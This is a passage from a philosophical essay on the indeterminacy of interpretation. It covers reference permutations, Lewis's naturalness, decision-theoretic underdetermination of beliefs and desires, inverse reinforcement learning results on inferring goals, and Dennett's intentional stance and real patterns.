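A better objection appeals to facts outside Anna's head. People use the word "Rome" because of a city, not a patch of sea. They have visited the city, or learned its name from others who had. According to a causal theory of reference, a name refers to whatever is at the start of such a chain. The shifted interpretation would then be wrong about "Rome" even if it gave the right truth conditions for every sentence. Williams agrees that the permutation argument doesn't refute causal theories. The argument assumes that we need only get whole sentences right.

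The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who made the argument famous, thought a causal theory was "just more theory". It consists of further sentences, such as "Names refer to the things that cause us to use them." If we shift "refer" and "cause" along with everything else, these sentences stay true too.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. A causal theorist requires that causes connect our words to things, not merely that the sentence "Our words are connected to things by causes" be true on some interpretation. Lewis admitted that the sceptic can never lose the debate, because we have to use words to explain how words get their reference, and the sceptic can always ask how those words got theirs. But our explanation might be correct even if it never satisfies the sceptic.

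Lewis's reply seems right, but it doesn't make the causal theory true. No causal chain links the word "very" to a thing called very, and numbers don't cause anyone to count. Causes may not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts either, because a rabbit can hardly cause a remark unless its parts do.

Davidson himself relied on causes, since his interpreter matches sentences with the circumstances that cause people to accept them. But he let causes determine only the truth conditions of sentences, not the reference of words. His reason was that only sentences have a use in communication, so all the evidence must concern sentences. This argument depends on his restrictions on what evidence the interpreter can use. If facts about how someone learned a word can help make an interpretation right, Davidson has no good reason to ignore them when deciding what the word refers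 to.

### Natural and miscellaneous classes

Putnam used reinterpretation to argue that if an interpretation only has to make our beliefs true, almost none of them could be false. Suppose a man believes that there are exactly two dragons, and that both breathe fire. We can make him right by choosing any two pebbles and taking "dragon" and "breathes fire" to be true of those pebbles and nothing else. We could do the same for any consistent theory, provided the world contains enough things.

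Lewis thought this was incredible, and concluded that something else must constrain reference. He proposed that some things and classes are more *eligible* for words to refer to than others, because they are more natural. The members of a natural class really resemble each other, whereas most classes are miscellaneous. His example of a less eligible thing was an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He could still refer to this object, so eligibility must come in degrees.

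Silver things are a more natural class than metal things, which are more natural than green things. All of these are more natural than "grue" things. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word, and on one version, something is grue if it is green and we examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and we don't. Lewis thought the most natural properties are the ones physicists discover, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. The best interpretation balances making our theories true with giving our words natural things to refer to.

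This explains what is wrong with the pebbles. It also counts against Davidson's shifted interpretation, since a definition of "100 miles south of a city in Italy" would normally include the definition of "city in Italy" and then add to it. But it doesn't leave us with exactly one interpretation. In a footnote, Lewis conceded that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

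Putnam called Lewis's natural classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts them, because physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental. Van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism", because Lewis holds that classes exist and that nature distinguishes some of them from the rest. Even if nature does distinguish some classes, we still need a reason to think that our words refer to them.

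Williams finds a reason for this constraint in Lewis's account of simplicity. We generally prefer simpler theories, and Lewis judged a theory's simplicity by how briefly we could state it in terms of natural properties. If the right interpretation is the best theory of someone's language, it should therefore favour natural classes for the same reason as any other theory. This makes the constraint principled, but Williams argues that it can also give the wrong answer. If the world is complicated enough and our language simple enough, the simplest theory may make our words refer to the wrong things. A definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long, so a bizarre interpretation with shorter definitions might count as a better theory than the ordinary one.

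*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends Lewis by treating "meaning is use plus naturalness" as a fallible rule of thumb rather than his theory. *Lewis on magnetism* similarly notes that in most of his work Lewis let conventions of use determine what words mean. If so, naturalness plays a smaller role in determining meaning, but it also can't rule out every shifted interpretation by itself. Lewis said it would be better to begin with people's attitudes and work out their language afterwards, though he thought this would only move the problem to the attitudes.

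### Green or blue

Davidson found that, over a definite range of shades, he called things green that other people called blue. Suppose he and a friend are looking at a turquoise vase, and he says it is green. She could conclude that he is wrong about its colour, or that he uses "green" for green things and also for bluish things close to green, in which case he is right.

The man who called a ketch a yawl presented the same choice, but we might learn more by asking him about other boats. Davidson thought the case of the vase might be impossible to settle, because the speaker's friend could adjust the rest of her interpretation to fit either answer. If he says that nothing green is blue, she can suppose that his word "blue" covers fewer shades than hers. Gross imagines the speaker insisting that by "green" he means green, and not green or bluish. His friend has to interpret this sentence too,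 and she can do so in a way that makes it true on either account.

Davidson traced this kind of indeterminacy to Quine's doubts about separating what is true because of meaning from what is true because of the world. If we could separate them, we could decide whether "Turquoise things are green" reflects how Davidson uses "green" or what he thinks about turquoise things. He denied that there is a principled way to decide this.

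Charity seems to favour the second account because it makes him right about the vase, but that account may also give him a false belief about his friend. If his word "green" covers turquoise and he assumes that hers does too, he will think she has misjudged the colour when she has only used a different word.

It might also help to ask him to match the vase to paint samples. If he puts it beside the grass-green ones, he probably sees the colour differently from his friend. If he matches it as she does, they probably differ only about the word. Davidson's example shows indeterminacy only if tests like these don't decide the matter.

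If they don't, the two accounts are less like Celsius and Fahrenheit than the two interpretations of "Rome" were. Moving everything 100 miles south preserves the logical relations and truth conditions that let us use sentences to keep track of beliefs. But "The vase is green" and "The vase is green or bluish" have different truth conditions, since only the second is true of a turquoise vase, so they can't both have the same truth conditions as his belief.

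Davidson could answer as he answered Hacking, that the speaker's remark is false in one language and true in another. This would make the case more like motion than temperature, since a boat drifting down a river is moving relative to the bank but not relative to the water, and both descriptions are correct. But the question "Was he wrong about the vase?" would then have no answer until we chose a language.

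We can probably accept this indeterminacy for a few shades of turquoise. Lewis also accepted moderate indeterminacy, in which rival interpretations have a lot in common. His example, taken from Hartry Field, is the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Later physicists distinguished two quantities that each fit much of what Newtonians said about mass, and Lewis thought the word might refer equally to both.

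### The bubble

Lewis also sketched two interpretations of a person that differ on almost everything beyond that person's surroundings. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops them into what he calls the *bubble puzzle*. The puzzle concerns beliefs and desires directly, so it doesn't depend on what anyone's words refer to.

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so the notes fly up and he can catch them. We would normally say that he wants to be rich and believes hitting the seesaw will get him the money. But suppose he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him. If he wants to be rich in a world like that, and believes hitting the seesaw will get him the money there, he has just as good a reason to hit it.

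We can apply this to everything Karl does. For each way the world might be, we imagine a twin world that is identical inside a bubble around Karl but empty outside it. The bubble has to include everything he directly perceives or does, so that nothing he sees or does distinguishes a world from its twin. For someone in a windowless room the bubble might be the room, but for someone looking at the stars it would be enormous. We then swap Karl's attitudes to each world and its twin. If he thought an ordinary world likely and wanted to live in it, we now say that he thought its twin likely and wanted to live there.

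Whether this works depends on how rational people choose. According to *evidential decision theory*, we should judge an action by how good we would expect things to be if we learned that we had done it. According to *causal decision theory*, we should first consider the background conditions we can't affect, weighting each by how likely we think it is. In Williams's example, a person is deciding whether to announce a progressive tax, and thinks there is a small chance of hellfire outside her bubble. The table gives the probability of each outcome and its value to her, with Williams's probabilities adjusted slightly to add up to 100 percent.

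| | Ordinary interpretation | Exchange the two worlds where she announces | Exchange the two backgrounds entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, announces | 1%, −100 | 49%, 10 | 49%, 10 |
| Hellfire outside, doesn't announce | 1%, −100 | 1%, −100 | 49%, 0 |
| Ordinary world, announces | 49%, 10 | 1%, −100 | 1%, −100 |
| Ordinary world, doesn't announce | 49%, 0 | 49%, 0 | 1%, −100 |
| Value of announcing, evidential theory | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
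| Value of announcing, causal theory | 7.8 | −45 | 7.8 |

Lewis swapped attitudes to single pairs of worlds, as in the middle column. This makes no difference according to evidential decision theory. But it makes hellfire as likely as an ordinary background, so announcing the tax becomes much worse according to causal decision theory. Lewis accepted causal decision theory, so his sketch fails by his own standards. Williams repairs it by swapping the two backgrounds entirely, which leaves the value of every action unchanged under both theories.

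If both interpretations of Karl were correct, there would be no fact about whether he ever thinks about distant stars or only about a region where it looks as if there are stars. This is far more radical than being unsure what he calls green. An idealist like George Berkeley could avoid the problem by denying that there is any world beyond our experience for Karl to think about. Most of us would rather look for another constraint on interpretation. Lewis again suggested natural properties, but Williams thinks they are much harder to apply to beliefs unless we assume that beliefs are made up of something like words.

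Charity offers a simpler answer. Both interpretations make Karl consistent and give him reasons for what he does, so coherence can't decide between them. But the world doesn't stop behaving normally a few hundred miles away, so an interpreter who wants Karl's beliefs to be largely true has a reason to reject the bubble interpretation. Lewis's later principle also excludes it, because Karl has no good reason to expect such a boundary and it would not be sensible to assume one from the start. His evidence can't show that the assumption is unreasonable, since he would have the same evidence in a bubble. We therefore need standards for reasonable belief as well as the facts about what Karl perceives and chooses.

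## Reading beliefs and desires from choices

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how a rational person's choices depend on her beliefs and desires. It bears on the bubble puzzle because decision theorists can prove how far we can change someone's beliefs and desires together without changing any of her preferences.

Decision theorists represent how strongly a person believes something as a *probability*, from 0 to 1, and how much she would value it as a *utility*. A rational person prefers the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. An observer sees only what she prefers. If Anna pays £4 for a ticket that pays £10 if a certain horse wins, she may think the horse has a good chance, or she may think it has little chance but badly want a win. The ketch and yawl example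 raised the same problem, but with belief and meaning instead of belief and desire.

### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in the 1920s by starting with an event whose probability he could find without knowing any utilities. Suppose Anna would rather go to the seaside than to a museum. We offer her two gambles on a coin. One sends her to the seaside if the coin lands heads and to the museum if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. If she has no preference between the gambles, and doesn't care how the coin lands apart from where it sends her, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Otherwise she would choose the gamble that sent her to the seaside on the result she thought more likely.

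We can now use the coin to measure utilities. Let the museum have utility 0 and the seaside 1. If Anna would be just as happy with a guaranteed trip to the cinema as with a coin gamble between the seaside and the museum, the cinema has utility 0.5. If she would be just as happy with a picnic as with a coin gamble between the seaside and the cinema, the picnic has utility 0.75.

Utilities then let us measure other probabilities. We offer Anna the seaside if Leeds win on Saturday and the museum if they don't, and she finds this exactly as good as the picnic. Provided she doesn't otherwise care about the match, she thinks Leeds have a 75 percent chance of winning. We chose 0 and 1 arbitrarily, as on a temperature scale, but we would have got 75 percent whatever numbers we had chosen.

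The method works only if Anna's preferences are consistent. If she prefers the seaside to the cinema, the cinema to the museum and the museum to the seaside, no utilities will match her preferences. Her probabilities also have to be consistent. If she thought rain and no rain each had a 60 percent chance, she would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, and lose 20p whatever the weather.

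Davidson thought these requirements play the same role in decision theory that charity plays in interpretation. Anna's values and beliefs must fit together rationally, but she need not value any particular thing. He noted that people in experiments seldom meet the requirements perfectly, though they seldom violate them absurdly. The requirements match only the half of charity that concerns coherence, since Ramsey's method would work just as well if Anna were certain that Leeds would win every match.

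### Preferring one sentence true

Experimenters usually describe the gambles in words and assume their subjects understand those words the same way the experimenters do. Someone interpreting Kurt from scratch can't assume this. In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson tried to infer probabilities, utilities and meanings at once.

He also wanted to repair his earlier method, which began with the sentences that Kurt holds true. To interpret a word like "nucleus", an interpreter has to know which sentences Kurt counts as evidence for which others. She can learn this from how much his confidence in one sentence rises when his confidence in another rises, so she needs to know his degrees of belief.

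Davidson therefore let her start with a different attitude of Kurt's, his preference that one sentence be true rather than another. She can know that Kurt would rather have "Es regnet" true than "Es schneit" without knowing what either sentence means. But she can't use Ramsey's gambles, because she would have to understand Kurt's language quite well to know that he understood a sentence as offering him a gamble.

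The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already worked out a decision theory without gambles. In his theory, the value of a sentence is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If *s* and *t* can't both be true, and at least one of them has some chance of being true, then:

V(*s* or *t*) = [P(*s*)V(*s*) + P(*t*)V(*t*)] / [P(*s*) + P(*t*)]

Jeffrey gave the value 0 to a logical truth such as "It is raining or it isn't", since nobody has reason to welcome or regret it. If *t* is the denial of *s*, we can then work out the probability of *s* from two values, provided they differ:

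P(*s*) = V(not *s*) / [V(not *s*) − V(*s*)]

We can think of these values as measuring how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose Kurt would be as pleased to learn that a friend is visiting as to learn that a parcel is coming. If he would be more upset to learn that the friend isn't visiting than that the parcel isn't coming, he must have thought the visit more likely.

To use the formula, the interpreter has to know which sentence denies which. The formula implies that a sentence and its denial can't both be better than a logical truth, or both worse. Davidson used this fact to identify the logical operator "not both", written here as a vertical stroke. "*s* | *s*" denies *s*, and "(*t* | *u*) | ((*t* | *u*) | (*t* | *u*))" is true whatever *t* and *u* mean. To test whether one of Kurt's expressions means "not both", the interpreter checks whether *s* and "*s* | *s*" are never both better,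 or both worse, than the long sentence. Davidson showed that if this holds for all sentences, and if "*s* | *s*" doesn't have the same value for every *s*, the expression can only mean "not both". Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from this one operator.

Once the interpreter has identified the logical words, she can work out a probability and a value for every sentence, although she still doesn't know what any sentence is about. Next she looks for the words for "all" and "some", then considers what causes Kurt's attitudes, as in Davidson's earlier method.

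Few languages have a single word for "not both", and Davidson assumed that the interpreter had already found an expression whose effect depends only on whether the sentences it joins are true. Still, he showed that preferences between sentences contain far more information about logical words than we might expect. He only sketched how to interpret the rest of the language, and admitted that some of his principles for doing so were vague.

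### Trading probability against value

Jeffrey's theory gives less definite results than Ramsey's. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved how much freedom remains, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, also discussed how Jeffrey's theory relates to older ones. Suppose probabilities P and values V fit someone's preferences. Then so do P′ and V′, where for every sentence X:

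P′(X) = P(X)(*c*V(X) + *d*)

V′(X) = (*a*V(X) + *b*) / (*c*V(X) + *d*)

We can choose any four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions. First, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, which keeps the preferences in the same order. Second, the expression *c*V(X) + *d* must be positive for every X, so that no probability becomes negative. Third, that expression must equal 1 when X is a logical truth, so that logical truths still have probability 1.

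For example, suppose Anna prefers dry weather to rain, and choose *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.

| | "Even chance" interpretation | "One in four" interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of rain | −1 | −2 |
| Probability of dry weather | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of dry weather | 1 | 2/3 |
| Value of "rain or dry" | 0 | 0 |

On the "one in four" interpretation, Anna thinks rain is less likely but minds it more. Both interpretations rank dry weather above "rain or dry", and "rain or dry" above rain. If we change the probability and value of everything else she cares about in the same way, both interpretations will fit all her preferences equally well.

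Davidson welcomed this freedom, comparing it to reinterpreting someone's words and adjusting the beliefs we attribute to her to compensate. It is a better example than most of his others because we have a rule for converting one interpretation into the other. But the two interpretations differ on whether Anna thinks rain is as likely as dry weather. If only her preferences count, there is no fact about this, just as there is no fact about whether a bath is "twice as hot" as a room.

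That is hard to accept, but we don't have to if charity also requires reasonable beliefs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Anna bets on rain or on dry weather. Winning would raise the value of her day by 0.5, and losing would lower it by 0.5. On the "even chance" interpretation, she thinks the weather has nothing to do with which bet she gets, so she gives each of the four combinations of bet and weather a probability of 0.25.

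| | Value | Probability, "even chance" | Probability, "one in four" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on rain, and it rains | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Bets on rain, and it stays dry | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Bets on dry weather, and it rains | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Bets on dry weather, and it stays dry | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

The values in the table are those of the "even chance" interpretation, and Bolker's formula gives the probabilities in the last column. On the "one in four" interpretation, Anna thinks the chance of rain is 37.5 percent if the coin gives her the bet on rain, but only 12.5 percent if it gives her the bet on dry weather. Both interpretations make her preferences coherent, but only the "even chance" one makes her beliefs about the coin sensible, because she has no reason to think the coin predicts the weather. Ramsey avoided this choice by assuming that people don't think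 a prize affects the result of the coin toss that decides who gets it.

The freedom also shrinks as people care more about other things. In the example, *c* can be 0.5 only if nothing is as bad for Anna as −2, because 0.5 × (−2) + 1 is 0. If the best and worst things she can imagine have values of 100 and −100, *c* has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and her probability of rain between 49.5 and 50.5 percent. If her values have no limit in either direction, *c* has to be 0. Her probabilities are then unique, and we can change her values only as we change a temperature scale. Perhaps nobody's values are unlimited, but most people care about some things far more than about the weather.

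James Joyce, a philosopher who works on causal decision theory, removed the freedom by starting with judgements that one thing is at least as likely as another, as well as with preferences. If Anna judges rain and dry weather equally likely, the "one in four" interpretation is wrong. This seems the natural solution for anyone who can talk to Anna. But Davidson's interpreter would first have to use Kurt's preferences to work out which of his judgements are about likelihood, and those are the same preferences that left the question open.

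### Degrees of belief from 1 to 10

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described an alternative in which degrees of belief aren't probabilities. Suppose Anna's preferences fit the probabilities *p*. Zynda instead assigned her the degrees of belief *b* = 9*p* + 1, which run from 1 for something she thinks impossible to 10 for something she is certain of. He also gave her a different rule for choosing. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her degree of belief in it, adds up the results, and subtracts the sum of the utilities.

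Suppose Anna is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If *p* is 1/3 for rain and 2/3 for dry weather, then *b* is 4 for rain and 7 for dry weather.

| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility | Zynda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2 | 1 | 4/3 | (4 × 2) + (7 × 1) − 3 = 12 |
| Leave it at home | −3 | 3 | 1 | (4 × −3) + (7 × 3) − 0 = 9 |

Zynda's rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so the two rules always lead to the same choices. But his degrees of belief break the laws of probability, because the numbers for rain and dry weather add up to 11, while certainty is 10.

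Zynda used his example against a popular argument that a rational person's degrees of belief must be probabilities because her preferences fit some set of probabilities. The argument needs another premise, since her preferences fit *b* equally well. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives further alternatives to *p*, including 10*p* and a wavy curve that turns an even chance into 0.6 but keeps all events in the same order of likelihood.

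It is less clear that Zynda gave Anna different beliefs. His numbers also obey a law: for two events that can't both happen, the degree of belief in one or the other is the sum of the two degrees minus 1. We can translate everything we say about *p* into a statement about *b*, as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both interpretations imply that Anna thinks dry weather is more likely than rain. So although Zynda's interpretation looks much stranger than the "one in four" interpretation, it conflicts less with what we ordinarily say about her. The interpretations using *p* and *b* are equally correct unless someone can point to a fact about Anna's mind that fits only one set of numbers.

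### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

Bolker and Zynda both assumed that Anna chooses well by her own standards. Without that assumption, almost any goal is compatible with anything she does. Computer scientists face this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program estimates an agent's *reward function* from the agent's behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation for how well it serves the agent's goal.

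Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The two imagined an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would teach her nothing new.

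She still can't rule out any reward function. For any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose Karl always eats the apple and leaves the mud. The observer could credit him with any of these combinations:

- He wants to eat apples and acts on what he wants.
- He wants nothing, and his planner simply makes him eat apples.
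- His only goal is to do, in each situation, exactly what he in fact does.
- He wants to eat mud and avoid apples, and always does the opposite of what would get him what he wants.

The apple and mud example generalizes. If we flip the sign of every number in the reward function and also make the planner do the opposite, the two changes cancel out. An anti-rational agent with the goal −*R* therefore behaves exactly like a rational agent with the goal *R*.

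The simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Karl's behaviour may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both parts together. If a pair fits Karl's behaviour, a program for it can also produce that behaviour, with a short extra instruction to run the planner. From his behaviour, another short instruction produces the planner that ignores all goals, or the goal of doing whatever he does. These odd pairs must therefore be nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Going from *R* to −*R* also takes only a short instruction, so simplicity can't clearly favour the sensible goal over its opposite.

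The proof requires a programming language in which these instructions are short, but someone could design a language that describes Karl's real goals with a single symbol. The proof also allows small differences in length, which can matter. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra binary digit halves the probability, so ten extra digits make a pair about a thousand times less likely. But which of *R* and −*R* has the shorter program depends on the language, and the choice of language shouldn't determine whether we conclude that Karl wants to eat mud.

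Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that a realistic account of someone's biases and goals would be much more complicated than the odd pairs. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details, but a critic could reply that any description of how people behave has to include them too. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might even work by describing her real biases and goals, in which case the odd pairs would contain that description and be no simpler. This is a good objection, but it doesn't help much against −*R*, which needs only a few more symbols.

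Lewis's constraints on interpretation exclude all the odd pairs. A Karl who wants nothing has no reason to eat the apple, and a Karl who wants to eat mud has a reason not to, so rationalization rules out both. Lewis's principle of charity rules out a Karl whose only goal is to do exactly what he does, because nobody in his place would want only that. Rationalization doesn't exclude this goal, since Karl always achieves it. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly concluded that because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, they must share assumptions about what people want and what counts as reasonable, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

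−*R* can also be understood harmlessly, as a measure of what Karl is trying to avoid. *R* and −*R* then describe the same goal on two scales. Engineers often give a machine a penalty to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and the machine does the same thing either way. *R* and −*R* conflict only if −*R* measures what Karl wants, and then −*R* is wrong, because a state that reliably makes him avoid mud, and never makes him seek it, isn't a desire to eat mud.

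The same reversal causes trouble for Davidson's unified theory, because an interpreter can take every one of Kurt's preferences for its opposite and still get an orderly theory. Multiplying every value by −1 leaves the probabilities given by Jeffrey's formula unchanged, and Kurt's expression for "not both" still passes the test. On her theory, Kurt hopes for sore feet and dreads good coffee. Davidson thought that an interpreter who misidentified which sentences Kurt preferred true would soon find that her theory stopped making sense, but she can discover this mistake only by considering what Kurt does to get coffee and what a person like him would want.

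### Which goals behaviour can reveal

If we assume we know how someone's goals lead to his behaviour, we can learn much more about those goals from what he does. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much we can learn under several standard assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that a person always chooses the option he likes best. If a man always takes coffee when he could have coffee, tea or water, we then know that he likes coffee best but not whether he prefers tea to water. We learn more if we assume that his choices are noisy, meaning that he usually chooses the best option and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. If he occasionally takes tea and hardly ever takes water, he prefers tea. But to know how strongly he prefers it, we have to know how noisy his choices are, because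 someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly can behave exactly like someone who cares less and chooses carefully.

Skalse and Abate proved that if we know how noisy someone's choices are, only two kinds of change to the reward function leave behaviour unchanged. The first is *potential shaping*, which gives each situation a number and adds to the reward for each step the number of the situation it leads to, minus the number of the situation it leaves. For example, adding 5 points whenever a cyclist rides up to a village and subtracting 5 whenever he rides back down leaves the total for a round trip unchanged. If he cares less about later rewards, we have to discount the later number in the same way. The second kind changes the rewards for the possible results of an action without changing their average. Neither kind changes how the possible ways of behaving are ranked, so both are harmless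 as long as the cyclist's surroundings stay the same.

Two interpretations that predict the same choices can predict very different ones if a man's surroundings change. Suppose he can take 3 points for certain or toss a fair coin for 4 points on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth 2 points on average, so he usually takes the 3. Another interpreter might say that he gains 1,004 points on heads and loses 1,000 on tails. The average is still 2 points, so she would predict the same behaviour. Now suppose the coin lands heads 51 percent of the time. On the first interpretation the toss is worth 2.04 points, and he should still usually take the 3. On the second it is worth 22.04, and he should nearly always toss the coin. Each way of assigning points is a reward function, and Skalse and Abate proved that even the smallest change in how actions lead to results can make two such functions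 disagree as much as any two can.

The modest and extravagant interpretations make different predictions about what he would do with the biased coin, so they aren't equally correct. His choices with the fair coin don't show which is better, but we can find out by changing the coin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments lets us predict it in new ones, even if the reward function isn't completely determined. Varying the environment wouldn't rule out the interpretation that Karl wants to eat mud, because an interpreter who holds it makes the same predictions as everyone else in every environment.

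These results also assume that we are right about how goals lead to behaviour, and we often aren't. A newcomer to a town might take a long route to the station for weeks because she doesn't know the short one. A program that assumed she was choosing well would infer that she liked the walk. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still learning to act well, and found that an observer can be sure of working out their goals in some settings but not others.

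People also treat the near future differently from the distant future. A man may prefer £10 today to £11 tomorrow, but prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, he takes the £10. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines how much we can learn about the goals of people like him. We could say that he wants the larger sum all along and gives in to temptation, or that he especially values having money straight away and makes no mistake in taking it.

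We might say either of these things about someone we know, whereas we would be unlikely to say that his goal is to eat mud. If we find evidence that he regrets taking the £10, or that he would pay somebody to keep it from him, temptation is the better explanation. If he takes the money every time without regret and never tries to stop himself, charity gives us little reason to prefer either interpretation, and there may be no fact about which is right.

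## Dennett's alternative: patterns that support prediction

Both explanations of the man's behaviour predict that he will take his £10, so someone who only wanted to know whether he would take it could use either. In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an interpretation is right if it predicts behaviour best, and that people have the beliefs and desires it assigns to them. He later argued that two interpretations could be equally good and still give different predictions about what someone will do next.

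### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards an alarm clock works out from the laws of physics how its parts will move. If she takes the *design stance*, she assumes that the clock will do what it was designed to do. She expects it to ring at the time it is set for, and doesn't need to know whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. This is much quicker, but it fails when the clock can't work as designed, for example because it is full of liquid helium.

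Neither stance helps much against a chess computer, because hardly anyone could work out its next move from its circuits or its program. We do better if we treat the computer as an opponent who knows the position and wants to win. Most legal moves in a typical position are pointless, and Dennett thought that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. To take the *intentional stance* is to predict a system by treating it as a rational agent.

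Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. She assumes that it believes all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. We assume that a guest at a party knows where the door is, but not how many other guests wear glasses. False beliefs need a special explanation, and Dennett thought the explanation would consist mainly of true beliefs. A man who falsely believes there is a snake on the next barstool may correctly believe that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

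These rules are a version of the principle of charity, but Dennett justified them by how well they let us predict behaviour. He claimed that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance. He thought the strategy works on people because they have evolved to believe and want roughly what they ought to, though he admitted that this explains little about how their brains do so.

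His claim seems to make beliefs depend on our ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every particle in our bodies, and so would have no use for the intentional stance. Dennett replied that Martians who saw only the particles would miss what different movements have in common. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of her fingers and voice, and the market will respond in the same way.

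In Dennett's example, a Martian and a human overhear a woman on the telephone repeating that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asking him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the car's every movement, including when it slows down to avoid a collision. The Martian would be amazed that the human got it right without knowing any of this. The success of the intentional stance doesn't depend on us, even though we can choose whether to take it.

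### When a pattern is real

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained more exactly what the Martians would miss. He used small pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. A computer program drew five black bars by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, but it also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random. The bars are obvious when few dots are wrong but can't be seen when half of them are.

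Sending an exact copy of a picture by giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or 900 answers to yes-or-no questions. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counted a picture as random if no description of it is shorter than the full list of dots. A pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than that list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

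We can use information theory to calculate how many bits we can save. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the best code needs on average 900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits to specify which dots are wrong, plus a few dozen bits to describe the bars.

| Dots in the wrong colour | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

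A code has to work for every possible picture of 900 dots, and there are so many that most of their names would have to be about 900 bits long, even if we called one picture "F" and sent it as a single letter.

By this test, even a very faint pattern is real, since any saving is enough. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how strong a form of realism this is, and proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. We could interpret the raindrops on a window as a game of chess, but the program would have to be long enough to contain the whole game.

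Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of squares, each on or off. At every step, a square stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

But there are quicker ways to predict it. One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The squares themselves never move, but if nothing is in the glider's way, someone who thinks of it as a moving object can say where it will be in 400 steps without working out the steps in between.

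Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of squares could work as a computer, so it could also play chess. An observer could predict what this arrangement would do by following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she recognised that it was playing chess, she could look for White's best move instead. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might damage it, but she would save an enormous amount of work.

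### Two interpreters who both win

If we accept some errors to save work, we have to decide how many. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a picture. Suppose a third of the dots don't fit the pattern of bars, and both men get even odds. Jones always bets that the next dot will fit the bars, so he wins two bets out of three and averages a profit of 33p for every £1 he stakes. Brown has found a complicated regularity in the dots that don't fit, so he wins 95 percent of his bets and averages 90p for every £1. But his calculations take three times as long, so Jones makes £1 in the time Brown takes to make 90p.

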